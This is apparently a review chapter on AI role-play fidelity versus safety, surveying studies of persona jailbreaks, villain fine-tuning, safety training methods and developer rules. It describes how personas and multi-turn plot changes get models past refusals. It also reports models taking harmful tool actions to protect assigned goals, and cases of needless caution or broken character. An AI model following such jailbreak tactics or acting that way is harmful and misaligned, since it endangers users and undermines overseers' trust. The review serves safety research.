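In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly measured what a model would have done in the same scene with no character to play, which none of these scores shows. They took 20 recent English short stories and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, after checking that none of the six models in the study had memorized them. They stopped each story 50% to 70% of the way through and used another model to turn the text up to that point into a simulated world with detailed character profiles. One of the six models then played all the main characters, and the story continued without anyone steering the plot.

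The profile and the model both influence what a character does. To separate their effects, the researchers found the moments where a character made a consequential choice and reran each one without the profile. The model still had the character's name, location, factual memories and everything that had happened so far, but no description of his personality, values or habits. The choice it made without the profile is its default.

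A judge model rated each action on a five-step scale of forcefulness: yielding, holding back, pressing on, openly opposing someone, and crossing a line. Crossing a line covers force, threats, theft, deception and rule-breaking. The judge also decided which step the character ought to take, based on the profile and the situation, without seeing the action. Zhang and colleagues based their main results on 2,824 of the 3,846 choices, those made by characters who had shown in interviews during the story that they still knew who they were.

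In about three-quarters of these choices, the model's default action already fitted the profile. The profile visibly changed the action to one that suited the character in only 7% to 18% of choices, depending on the model. The true figure may be higher, because the rerun kept the story's history, which the profile had already shaped. Even so, much of what looks like faithful role-play seems to be what the model would have done anyway.

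The default was less forceful than the profile required in about one choice in six and more forceful in about one in ten, which is the basis for concluding that the model is more cautious than the character. For five of the six models, adding the profile made actions more forceful by an average of 0.12 to 0.23 steps. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the change was only 0.03.

The next table shows what happened once a model had the profile, as percentages pooled across all six models. The figures come from Zhang and colleagues, except those in the column on going further, which are 100 minus the sum of the previous two columns.

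| What the profile called for | Share of choices | Matched | Stopped short | Went further | Default matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5 | 67 | 0 | 33 | 59 |
| Hold back | 6.8 | 69 | 3 | 28 | 66 |
| Press on | 52.9 | 86 | 3 | 11 | 80 |
| Oppose | 18.3 | 85 | 8 | 7 | 70 |
| Cross a line | 17.5 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 66 |

When each row is weighted by its share, the characters did less than their profiles called for in about 7% of choices and more in about 10%. So the caution appears mostly when the model has no profile, and a good profile largely overcomes it. Crossing a line is the top of the scale, so a character can only miss it by doing less. This applies to the 20% of cases that Zhang and colleagues stress, in which a character should have crossed a line and did not. GPT-5.5 showed the most restraint, crossing the line in only 64% of the cases that called for it, against 79% to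 87% for the other models.

The endings are better evidence of a pull toward caution. The central conflict was resolved in 39 of the 40 original stories, but only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal. Another 118 reached a standstill, and 102 were still open when they ran out of rounds or time. In one original story, a secretary accepts an offer that would save her cousin, but in all six models' replays she neither accepts nor refuses. Each decision may be defensible for the character, but the story is poor when every character waits.

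The models playing the characters may not be the only cause of this. The same GPT model decided the consequences of every action in every replay, and Zhang and colleagues did not try replacing it. The profiles help, but not enough. When the team ran GPT-5.5 through all 40 stories without them, the plots became quieter and even less resolved.

A character can also state values that it does not act on. In one story, Isolde Varne's profile puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. When Claude Sonnet 5 played her, it affirmed this in every interview and scored 100 for her traits. But when the profile called for a forceful move, she backed off, just as the model did with no profile. Across characters, interview scores were almost unrelated to how much the profile changed the characters' choices. Interviews would therefore not reveal the return of the assistant's values.

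### Writers, game makers and researchers

Writers notice this problem most, but they can also fix it. A novelist who finds a villain dull can rewrite him. Game makers have less control, because the model generates the character's lines while a player is talking to it.

*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested models playing a game antagonist with simulated players. The models had to stay menacing and in character while respecting the player's safety signals. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73% of conversations, while Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B overrode the player's safety signals in 58% and 62%, respectively. These rates are probably higher than a game studio would see, because the researchers searched for players who would cause failures. Still, the results show that a model's ability to stay in character can be a fault when a real person wants the scene to stop.

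An assistant's helpfulness, like its caution, can make it break character. Ghate and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to play a tutor who guides students without giving them complete solutions, and it clearly broke this rule in 83.6% of conversations. The tutor role contains nothing harmful for safety training to suppress. The model went back to answering the question, as an assistant usually does.

The harm from the pull toward the assistant persona may be least visible to researchers who use models to simulate people. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) warns that models trained to be more helpful, honest and harmless than people may behave quite differently in groups than people do. A simulated town may cooperate because its policies are good, or because an assistant is playing all the residents. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents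 Society* (2025) found that some models default to self-interest in simulated societies while others behave as altruists, so the choice of model partly determines the result. Unlike the novelist, a researcher may have no way to notice that the characters are too nice, because the simulation was supposed to show how people behave.

### Harm in a story and harm through it

The lost fidelity matters only if it brings no benefit. If the smuggler betrays his partner, the only victim is fictional, but if he gives working instructions for a serious crime, a reader can carry them out. A model that makes the smuggler loyal therefore weakens the novel without protecting anyone.

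Harm within a story and harm outside it are easy to confuse because they often appear in the same scene. When a villain poisons a king, a model can keep the murder and leave out the recipe for the poison. Rewriting the poisoning as a stern conversation changes the plot for no benefit. A passage is dangerous if somebody could use it to do harm outside the story, which has little to do with how wicked the character is.

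Jun and colleagues provide some direct evidence for this. They made immoral characters more faithful without retraining the model, by running it on two versions of the profile and exaggerating the difference:

z = z_full + α(z_full − z_clean)

Here z_full is the score for a possible next token with the full profile, z_clean is its score after the immoral parts are removed, and α sets the strength. They used α = 1. If a token scores −2 with the full profile and −3 with the cleaned one, its new score is −1. This makes the model more likely to use words that suit the villain in particular.

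With this method, Qwen3-8B's fidelity in scenes dominated by immoral characters rose from 6.39 to 14.38, and Mistral Small's rose from 15.78 to 24.38. A separate safety model checked every line. The share of immoral characters' lines that it flagged as unsafe roughly doubled but stayed below 1%, rising from 0.30% to 0.69% in Qwen3-8B and from 0.22% to 0.50% in Mistral Small.

In Qin and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers more than 70% of the time when it played a villain and received a harmful request. The two studies used different measures, but the gap is too large for that to explain. A villain has few occasions to say anything dangerous in an ordinary scene, but a user who wants dangerous help creates one. Jun and colleagues tested only scenes in which models talked to one another, and they acknowledge that a malicious user could exploit a more faithful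 villain. Their result supports letting a model play villains faithfully in harmless scenes, but it does not show that the same model would be safe under attack.

Manipulation is a harder case than instructions. A villain who deceives another character harms nobody, but if the user plays that character, the villain is deceiving a real person. *HumanLLM* (2026), which trains models to imitate human thinking more closely, warns that such models may become better at exploiting people's weaknesses. The check on Jun and colleagues' villains would not catch manipulation that builds up slowly over a long conversation, because it judged one line at a time.

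The distinction also weakens when the character can act, as a software agent does when it sends messages, changes records or spends money. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) tested models that could protect a goal by making a harmful tool call (an instruction to outside software). The models sometimes attempted the call early on, then refused. With a real tool, the refusal might come too late. These tests assigned goals rather than characters, but a character with a job title usually has goals too.

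A model may also be unable to tell whether a situation is real or fictional. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that when a model deceives someone in a test scenario, it is often unclear whether the model believes the scenario, is playing a part or thinks it is writing fiction. Larger and newer models found most of the scenarios in one such test unconvincing. A model that suspects everything is a test or a story might treat a real task as one, and users who want dangerous help have good reason to encourage that mistake. Some bias toward caution is reasonable when the model can't tell, because treating a real task as fiction can hurt someone, which is worse than spoiling a scene.

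In many cases, though, the model does not need to settle the question. Working instructions for a crime are equally dangerous in a sincere novel and a fake one, so the model can withhold them without deciding whether the novelist is honest. It can also treat a tool call as real unless the developer has told it that the tool affects only a game. Neither rule requires the smuggler to become kinder, more honest or more loyal to his partner. But neither solves the problem of a manipulative character who talks directly to the user. That character's words affect the user directly, so the model has to judge whether the user is still enjoying the story.

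## Training experiments: whether safety and faithful play can be combined

Several groups have tried to train a model that can play the novelist's smuggler faithfully and still withhold working instructions for a crime. Such a model would remove much of the conflict between safety and faithful play. The groups used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so its effects carry over to every later conversation, whereas a prompt affects only the conversation it appears in.

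Fine-tuning can also unintentionally weaken a model's anchoring to the Assistant persona when developers of role-playing systems use it to make characters more convincing.

### Role-play training and lost refusals

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, trained 95 copies of Llama 3 8B, each to play a different character from the role-play collection RoleBench. The average role-play score rose from 19.62 to 27.32, but the refusal rate for harmful AdvBench requests fell from 98.46% to 74.78%.

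The fall in refusals probably overstates the harm. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each reply explicitly rejected the request, so any other reply counted against the model. In one of their examples, the user asks what would happen if they gave their mother bleach to drink. A model trained to play Gaston, the vain hunter in Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, answered by boasting that no one drinks like Gaston. The reply is callous and uninformative, but it wouldn't help someone poison her.

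The rise in role-play scores is just as hard to interpret. The score measures how much a reply's wording overlaps with a reference answer, averaged over general instructions and questions about the character. The reference answers to the general instructions contain no role-play. RoleBench also measures how well a model imitates a character's way of speaking, but Zhao and colleagues left that part out because each of their models had only one character to play. The models evidently learned their material, but the score doesn't measure how well a model playing Gaston matches his voice or motives.

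How much the refusal rate fell depended heavily on the character. In a closer study of ten characters, the model trained as Freddy Krueger, the murderer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests, compared with 44.7% for Gaston, 88.9% for Stephen Hawking and 94.0% for a wise ruler called Queen Catherine. This spread suggests that the models also picked up the characters' values, because training that only weakened the assistant persona should have reduced refusals by about the same amount in all ten models. Qin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they assigned heroes and villains by prompt.

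### Villain dialogue and matching questions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, tested the effect of villains more directly. They marked 21 of the RoleBench characters as villains and trained Llama 3 8B on mixtures in which villains' dialogues made up 0% to 50% of the total. Every mixture had 25,458 dialogues, so the amount of training stayed the same. As the villains' share grew, the models scored higher on knowledge of their roles, style and playing antisocial characters, but lower on two safety measures for offensiveness and bias.

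The safety measures are multiple-choice questions about which statements or actions are acceptable. They test a model's judgment, but a model can judge well and still do harm, as the villains in Qin and colleagues' experiments often did. Tang and colleagues also seem to have used a version of Llama without assistant training, in which case there was no assistant persona to weaken. Their result shows that training on villain dialogue can teach bad judgment, but it is weaker evidence of how well a chat model's existing assistant persona would withstand the same training.

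Their account of when villains become dangerous is more useful. They argue that a villain and a question are each fairly safe alone, and that the risk comes when the question fits the villain's story. They call this risk coupling. Their example is the Joker, who can explain his philosophy or give instructions for making a bomb, much as the smuggler can discuss his bribes or explain how to commit a crime.

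To deal with risk coupling, the researchers trained models to write two numbers before each reply, one for how safe it should be and one for how well it should fit the role, and then to write a reply that matches them. They also generated 20 replies to each question that closely fitted a villain's story, and trained on the ones that a separate scoring model rated safe enough.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, using both steps raised Llama's safety score from 0.550 to 0.649 and its role-play score from 0.593 to 0.633. In a second model, Mistral Nemo 12B, safety rose from 0.645 to 0.722 but role-play fell from 0.673 to 0.644. Three graduate students also chatted with five villain characters and compared the conversations. They found the method about as good as competing methods at role-play and better on safety.

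A good safety score can hide a loss of faithfulness to the character, as one of the published conversations shows. A user asks the Joker whether there is a point where he draws the line. Models with ordinary training answer that he recognizes no lines, while the model with the safety method answers that he won't hurt children or target the innocent. Tang and colleagues present this as a strength, but the user hadn't asked for anything dangerous. The Joker has acquired some of the assistant's values, which makes no one safer and fails a writer who wanted the original character.

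### Staying close to the original model

Zhao and colleagues proposed a remedy for the damage they had measured, called Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT). It rests on the idea that some training examples do more harm than others, even when none of them looks dangerous. Each example is a question x with the character's reply y. To find the harmful ones, SaRFT runs the original model with three different prompts and computes two scores:

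s_role = log [ π_role(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

s_unsafe = log [ π_unsafe(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π_ref is the model with no added prompt, π_role is the model with a description of the character, and π_unsafe is the model with the same description plus instructions to behave badly. SaRFT flags an example when s_unsafe is the larger score. Suppose that, compared with no added prompt, a reply is twice as likely with the description and three times as likely with the description plus the bad instructions. The scores are then ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so SaRFT flags the example.

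π_ref appears in both scores and cancels out, so an example counts as harmful if the bad instructions make the reply more likely than the description alone does. By this test, 40.4% of Freddy Krueger's examples were harmful, compared with 19.7% of Stephen Hawking's.

SaRFT doesn't discard the flagged examples. It trains on all of them, but for the flagged ones it adds a penalty for moving away from the original model:

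L = L_CE + λ L_KL

L_CE is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the model learns to give the character's replies. L_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the probability distribution of the model being trained is from that of the original. The weight λ sets how much this penalty counts, and the researchers chose it separately for each character.

The table shows averages over the ten characters. The last column gives refusals under a well-known persona-based jailbreak.

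| Model | Training | Role-play score | Harmful requests refused (%) | Refused under the jailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 21.50 | 95.1 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 26.62 | 73.0 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | SaRFT | 26.91 | 87.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 18.84 | 94.3 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 26.44 | 81.3 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SaRFT | 26.33 | 92.0 | 76.9 |
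| Gemma 2 9B | None | 19.91 | 98.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Ordinary | 28.58 | 91.4 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SaRFT | 28.69 | 95.2 | 7.3 |

SaRFT kept essentially all of the role-play gain and restored between 56% and 82% of the lost refusals. At least on these measures, learning the character did not require most of the loss in safety.

The method worked less well against the jailbreak, recovering only 43% of Llama's lost refusals and 37% of Qwen's. Gemma had few refusals to recover, since it refused only 6% of these requests before any role-play training. A penalty for diverging from the original model can preserve that model's existing safety, but it doesn't train the model to refuse more requests than it originally did.

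Most of SaRFT's safety gain does not depend on how it picks examples. When Zhao and colleagues applied the penalty to the same number of randomly chosen examples, Llama refused 82.9% of harmful requests, compared with 73.0% after ordinary training and 87.1% with the full method. About 70% of the improvement therefore came from keeping the model close to its original behavior on some of the data. SaRFT's selection added about four percentage points of refusal and slightly better role-play.

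### Training a model to side with its role

Lai and colleagues deliberately trained in the opposite direction, to make models side with the role in dilemmas between its interests and ordinary ethics.

The experiments used two kinds of training. In one, the model imitated answers that sided with the role. In the other, it learned from pairs of answers to the same dilemma, with the answer that favored the role marked as better. Where possible, the two answers in a pair reasoned in the same style (either both weighed the two sides or neither did), so that the model would learn which choice to prefer rather than which style of argument.

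Both kinds worked. Before imitation training, Qwen2.5 7B sided with the role in 6% to 15% of dilemmas, depending on the type of role. Afterward, it did so in 80% to 89%. For roles in authority and government, such as judges, police officers and regulators, the share rose from 8% to 88%. In the dilemma about the community leader, the trained model gave in to the influential resident and justified this partly by personal gain.

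Lai and colleagues then tested whether the training had damaged other abilities: mathematics, general knowledge, graduate-level science, resistance to common misconceptions, and role-play on RoleBench. Qwen lost about three points on the misconceptions test and otherwise changed little. But they didn't test whether the trained models still refused harmful requests, with or without a persona-based jailbreak, so their claim to have preserved general abilities doesn't extend to safety.

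There is some reason to worry that this training weakens refusals. The models in *Beware of Your Po!* lost refusals after training that only taught them to talk like their characters, whereas these models learned to put a character's interests ahead of ethics. Every training example also rewarded siding with the role, and none showed a case in which the model should refuse. But choosing between two written options in a workplace dilemma is very different from answering a request for dangerous instructions, so the habit may not carry over. Running AdvBench on the models before and after training would be an easy first check.

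### Making the persona irrelevant to refusal

To make a model's safety independent of its persona, Li and colleagues use the model as its own teacher. For each harmful request, the training compares the model's answer without a persona (the teacher) with its answer under a persona (the student), and adds a penalty for the difference:

L = D_KL( π(· | q) ‖ π(· | p, q) )

As before, q is the harmful request, p is the persona, and D_KL is the KL divergence. Each training step treats the teacher's answer as fixed, so the penalty can only change the student's answer. Otherwise the model could also reduce the difference between the two answers by becoming less safe without a persona.

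A simplified case with only two outcomes, refusing and complying, shows how the penalty behaves. Say the model refuses a request 98% of the time without a persona but only 20% of the time when it plays a villain. The penalty is

0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.20) + 0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.80) ≈ 1.48

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If training raises the villain's refusals to 95%, the penalty falls to about 0.01. A persona that overturns the model's usual refusal therefore produces a strong correction, while one that hardly affects it produces almost none.

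The penalty compares probabilities for each next token, so it affects wording as well as the decision to refuse. If the model without a persona tends to refuse in the assistant's voice, the penalty makes that voice more likely when the model plays a persona too. In effect, the method trains the model to return to the assistant persona, but only for harmful requests.

In one published example of the result, a model playing a morally flexible trickster refuses a dangerous request because it is wrong, recommends a legal hobby, and adds that "The world needs more inventors, not more troublemakers." The reply keeps some of the trickster's informal manner, but the opinions are the assistant's. A novelist would have little reason to object to this refusal, since the request was dangerous.

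Besides the penalty, Li and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of safe and unsafe replies to requests with a persona, 10,000 pairs for requests without one, and 15,000 examples of ordinary helpful answers. To keep the model from learning that any persona is a sign of danger, they had another model rewrite a third of the helpful answers in the voices of random personas.

The next table gives the results before and after training. The attacks used a persona style that did not appear in training. CharacterEval is a benchmark of role-playing conversation, and higher scores are better.

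| Measure | Qwen2.5 7B before | Qwen2.5 7B after | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate with a persona (%) | 60.1 | 5.4 | 30.2 | 5.2 |
| Harmless requests refused (%) | 5.4 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 17.9 |
| CharacterEval, consistency with the character | 2.833 | 2.823 | 2.692 | 2.632 |
| CharacterEval, conversation | 3.645 | 3.631 | 3.463 | 3.434 |
| CharacterEval, appeal of the role-play | 3.054 | 3.054 | 2.860 | 2.815 |

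This is the best result in these studies for adding safety while keeping role-play. Successful attacks fell by more than 80% in both models, and no CharacterEval average fell by more than 0.06. Refusals of harmless requests rose by about four points in Qwen and five in Llama. On one set of 100 harmless requests, Llama refused 33, compared with 28 before. The harmless requests apparently came without a persona, so the figures may not show how often a model in character would now refuse an innocent question. CharacterEval partly tests this, but the published scores are overall averages, so a decline limited to villains could be hard to see.

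The penalty contributed less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. When Li and colleagues removed only the penalty, the attack success rate was 9.9% in Qwen and 7.2% in Llama, so the rest of the training accounts for about 92% of the improvement in each model. Still, the penalty eliminated nearly half of the remaining successful attacks in Qwen and lowered refusals of harmless requests from 11.4% to 9.1%. Reducing both is unusual, because more safety training often makes a model refuse more harmless requests too. Standard supervised fine-tuning, used for comparison, lowered Qwen's attack success rate to 12.2% but raised its refusals of harmless requests to 19.7%.

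A student model can't be expected to do much better than its teacher. Without an added persona, Qwen answered harmfully on 32.9% of a set of jailbreak prompts that people had shared online before training, and on 14.0% afterwards. With a persona, the trained model's rate was 17.6%. The added persona therefore made little difference after training, as the method intends, but the model still answered about one prompt in seven harmfully in its assistant persona.

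### Refusing in character

Li and colleagues' method lets the assistant's voice return when a request is harmful. Qin and colleagues tried to keep the character's voice even then. Their defense, MD-Shield, trains a model to refuse for the character's own reasons.

The training teaches the model to sort each request into one of four types: actionable in the real world, mildly harmful, capable of both good and bad use, or purely fictional. A magic spell in a fantasy story is purely fictional, so the model should supply it. The model should refuse an actionable request, such as one for cyberattack instructions, even within a fictional scene, because the answer could cause harm outside the story.

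Qin and colleagues made the training examples by having GPT-4 rewrite cases in which the original model had complied with a harmful request. GPT-4 first wrote an inner monologue in which the character feels the urge to comply, checks whether anyone could really get hurt, and rejects the idea that staying in character requires it to help. It then wrote the character's refusal. The refusal could not mention being an AI or cite a safety policy, so it needed a reason such as a thief's professional pride or a villain's contempt for petty crime.

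For mildly harmful requests, the character is supposed to offer a better alternative. In one example, a user asks Celaena Sardothien, the assassin heroine of a series of fantasy novels, for a defamatory letter. She rejects slander and suggests confronting the person lawfully, with evidence. The training keeps the character's name and voice but restores the assistant's values. Her answer is responsible, but respect for legal procedure seems out of character for an assassin.

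The final training set had only 180 of these examples, plus some harmless role-play to preserve the model's ability to hold ordinary conversations. Qin and colleagues used it to fine-tune Qwen3-8B and compared the result with two models trained to reason about safety in general. STAR-1 was trained on 1,000 examples of reasoning about written policies, and RealSafe-R1 on 15,000 examples of safety reasoning. The table gives attack success rates in percent, followed by role fidelity where the researchers measured it.

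| Test | Qwen3-8B before | MD-Shield | STAR-1 | RealSafe-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, role-play requests | 6.6 / 0.92 | 2.3 / 0.91 | 2.7 / 0.43 | 5.2 / 0.70 |
| MD-Trace, new requests | 25.8 / 0.95 | 8.6 / 0.98 | 10.9 / 0.96 | 5.0 / 0.93 |
| MD-Trace, new characters | 7.8 / 0.97 | 4.4 / 0.94 | 3.3 / 0.96 | 3.3 / 0.94 |
| PAP, persuasive requests | 40.7 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| JailbreakHub, jailbreaks found online | 14.2 | 4.8 | 9.8 | 1.6 |

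Qin and colleagues stress the result on SORRY-Bench, a general benchmark of refusals. MD-Shield and STAR-1 were almost equally safe there, but MD-Shield kept nearly all of the original model's fidelity, while STAR-1 lost more than half. One would expect this if STAR-1 dropped the character to refuse and MD-Shield didn't.

The other rows are less favorable to MD-Shield. RealSafe-R1 was safer in all four, and its fidelity was about as good where the researchers measured it. STAR-1 was also slightly safer than MD-Shield on new characters, with slightly higher fidelity. With 16 characters and five requests each, the safety difference would be about one answer. Still, in-character training had no visible advantage for characters the model hadn't trained on, the case a developer would care about most. MD-Shield's clearest merit may be that it achieved similar safety with far fewer examples.

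The way fidelity is scored also favors MD-Shield, because one of the three scoring questions is whether the reply stays in character when it refuses. Of the three models, only MD-Shield was trained to do this. STAR-1 still scored 0.96 on both MD-Trace tests, so general safety training doesn't always destroy the character. Qin and colleagues don't explain why STAR-1's fidelity collapsed only on SORRY-Bench.

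The starting rates are also a problem. In the main MD-Trace experiment, Qwen3-8B answered harmfully in about 46% of the rewritten scenes, averaged over the four moral levels. In the tests of the defense, the same model started at 25.8% for new requests and 7.8% for new characters. The held-out cases may have been easier, and they left little room for any defense to show an improvement. The PAP test left more room, but MD-Trace took its harmful requests from the same collection, so the test is not fully independent.

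It is also unclear which part of the training works. MD-Shield trains the model to rebut the argument that loyalty to the character requires compliance, yet STAR-1 achieved similar safety by training models to reason about policies. Training on the same refusals without the monologue would show whether the rebuttal matters. When Qin and colleagues put the rebuttal in the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B instead, the attack success rate fell only from 44.3% to 35.5%. They also did not measure refusals of harmless requests, so it remains untested whether the trained model allows purely fictional requests, as it is meant to.

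### Small models and short conversations

All of these experiments used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chat models. A larger model might learn the difference between a fictional crime and a usable recipe from fewer examples. It might also be better at finding new reasons to stay in character and comply with harmful requests.

The studies also used different automated judges, so their numbers can't be ranked against one another. Zhao and colleagues counted explicit refusals, Li and colleagues used a safety classifier, and Tang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. The same model could look safe by one measure and unsafe by another. For example, a harmless boast fails the refusal count because it isn't a refusal, would probably pass the safety classifier, and doesn't come up in the multiple-choice questions.

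Most of the tests stopped after one reply, and even the students who talked to the villains of Tang and colleagues had at most four turns. This matters most for in-character refusals, because the user can change the story to answer the character's reasons. If the smuggler says he doesn't deal with strangers, the user can claim to be his cousin, and if he wants payment first, the user can hand over imaginary gold. Either move removes his stated reason for refusing. A well-trained model would find another reason, but a single-reply test can't show that it will. A generic refusal is less vulnerable to this tactic, because nothing in the plot can change a rule about real crimes.

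An attacker would also adapt to the defense. Li and colleagues took the personas in their final test from work against a different model, so the results show that the training covers a new style of persona, but not how long it would hold up against someone searching for its weaknesses.

A more convincing test would have one trained model play villains in harmless scenes, then face harmful requests and continued arguments for ten or twenty turns. SaRFT comes closest so far because it evaluates both role-play and refusals in the same character-specific models, but it scores role-play by overlap with a reference answer, which is a poor measure of whether the model is still playing a villain.

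### When a convincing refusal misleads

Even if in-character refusal worked perfectly, a user might not realize that the model had refused. Suppose a novelist asks for something the model will not provide, and the smuggler it is playing spits on the floor and says he is no teacher. The scene stays intact, but the novelist may not know whether another approach could persuade the smuggler or whether the model will refuse regardless of the dialogue. The novelist could waste an hour trying, though nothing worse is likely to happen.

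The reason a character gives for refusing can also be false of the model. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a model playing Stephen Hawking was asked about making ammunition. A version trained with a rival method answered that, as a physicist, he had no knowledge of firearms. Hawking might well have said so, but the model presumably had some information on the subject and withheld it. The SaRFT version said that it could not provide instructions and referred the user to a professional, which was more honest but weaker role-play.

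This hardly matters for someone who set out to get dangerous help, because they can guess why the villain said no. It matters more when the model misjudges a harmless request. A user who gets a generic refusal knows that the system refused the request and can explain what they meant. But if the smuggler only sneers, the user may conclude that the information doesn't exist or that the model doesn't have it.

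The most serious case is a user in distress who asks about self-harm through a character, perhaps because it is easier than asking directly. This user needs to hear that the question is being taken seriously and where to find help. If the model plays a villain who refuses out of contempt, it withholds the dangerous information, and the exchange would count as a failed attack, but the contempt could make things worse. Returning to the assistant's voice protects the user in a way that a refusal alone does not.

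A model could handle most of these cases by refusing in character, then stepping out of the role for a sentence or two when the user seems to be at risk or sincerely asks why it won't answer. MD-Shield's training works against this because its refusals must not mention that the speaker is an AI, and its fidelity score would count stepping out of the role as a lapse. Developers who wanted to use MD-Shield this way would need to add training examples of when the model should step out of the role and answer as the assistant.

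## Deployed systems: developers' rules and observed reversions

Before releasing a model, companies have to decide when it should step out of a role, and some publish their rules, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude models. Both documents describe how a model should behave, which may differ from how it does behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The documents still help in judging reassertion, because researchers can count how often a model leaves a role in an experiment but need the developer's rules to know whether the developer wanted it to.

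### Who may assign a persona

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec ranks instructions in five levels by who gives them (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules come only from the Spec and its detailed policies, and nobody can override them. Instructions from OpenAI come next, followed by those from the developer who builds a product on the model, then those from the user. Guidelines rank lowest and can be overridden implicitly. OpenAI's example is the default against swearing, which lapses when a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate.

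A persona is an ordinary instruction from a developer or a user, so the model should normally adopt it. The novelist's smuggler can curse, cheat and despise customs officers. If a user asks him for help with violence or weapons, the model must still follow the root rules, which outrank his persona. This is close to Li and colleagues' condition that a persona should not affect safety.

The model's own earlier replies have no authority in this ranking. This helps in a long role-play, where each answer can seem to justify the next. If the model, playing the smuggler, has already explained how he bribes officials, that reply doesn't permit it to go further.

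In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking essentially unchanged.

The revision does change how OpenAI describes the default character. The 2025 text said that the model was designed to play one participant in a conversation, called the assistant, and used "model" and "assistant" almost interchangeably. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new text calls the model GPT. The new text also drops most of the detailed rules about style. Mowshowitz objects that the deleted passages covered kindness, curiosity and love of humanity, which are more than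 style. OpenAI now seems to specify less of the assistant's personality while keeping most of the limits on its conduct. That could make role-play easier, since the model would have a less distinctive manner to return to, but nobody has shown that the new wording changes how the models play characters.

Under another new rule for software agents, GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. A model playing a ruthless trader would therefore have to assume that its trades affect real accounts. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, and treating the main effect of a trade as fictional would indeed make little sense.

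Anthropic's January 2026 constitution also lets companies give Claude a persona with a different name and personality, but not use it to make Claude abandon its principles. The constitution compares Claude to an actor whose own values stay the same from part to part. The comparison assumes that a model can keep the assistant's values while expressing different ones, which the villain personas in Qin and colleagues' experiments often failed to do.

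Anthropic and OpenAI have differed most clearly on whether a persona may deny being an AI. Anthropic's constitution forbids Claude to deny it to anyone who asks directly and sincerely, whatever its persona, though role-play set up by the user doesn't count as lying. OpenAI's 2025 text made honesty a user-level rule, which a developer can explicitly override, and gave a persona that doesn't admit to being an AI as an example of a reasonable request. OpenAI promised that customization in its own consumer products would not override any rule above guideline level. The 2026 revision names honesty as a core value, which is too general to settle what a persona may claim.

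How the rule applies depends on whether the user asks sincerely. If the novelist has a sailor ask the smuggler whether he is a machine, the question belongs to the scene and the smuggler can laugh at it. But a lonely user who types the same words may need a true answer. The model has to tell these cases apart however the rule is worded.

### A companion whose user is in danger

Suppose a company runs a companion app with a character called Mara. The company instructs the model to be affectionate, stay in character and never mention being an AI. After some weeks, a user tells Mara that they no longer want to live.

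Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should point the user to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, regardless of what the company has told it. If the user sincerely asks whether Mara is a person, Claude must not say yes. Neither rule requires Claude to drop Mara's voice. Mara could say, with her usual warmth, that she is worried and wants the user to call someone now. Claude must still use its own judgment and give the necessary information, but it has to address whether Mara is a person only if the user sincerely asks.

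OpenAI's ranking would likewise stop the company from ordering Mara to give instructions for self-harm, which the 2025 text lists among the harms that can justify refusing an instruction. The duty to offer help varies by product. OpenAI commits to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages other developers to do the same but does not require it, although they must still obey its usage policies. The promise would therefore apply to Mara in ChatGPT but might not apply to her in another developer's app, where users may not know which company's model they are using.

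An affectionate companion character may harm a teenage user well before any emergency. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the Model Spec clarified its principles on appropriate relational interactions for teens.

In Mara's case, the failure is that the model stays fully in role. This can happen without any attack, as it did in Llama's conversation with a lonely user in Lu and colleagues' study. A rule about emergencies helps only if the model recognizes the emergency while playing Mara.

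### What young Character.AI users complain about

On Character.AI, people write descriptions of characters and a language model plays them. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) studied how young people use the service. They drew on its official community on the chat platform Discord, analyzing 4,172 self-introductions and 148 posts by users who said they were under 18. Half of those who introduced themselves gave an age between 13 and 17.

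Some of the complaints describe reassertion precisely. One teenage user asked for villains who were actually evil, because too many of them would "suddenly have morals" and say they don't murder people. These villains seem to have kept talking in character and lost only their values, as the models in Lai and colleagues' dilemmas often did. The user noticed this kind of lapse at once, though role-play researchers need long rubrics to detect it.

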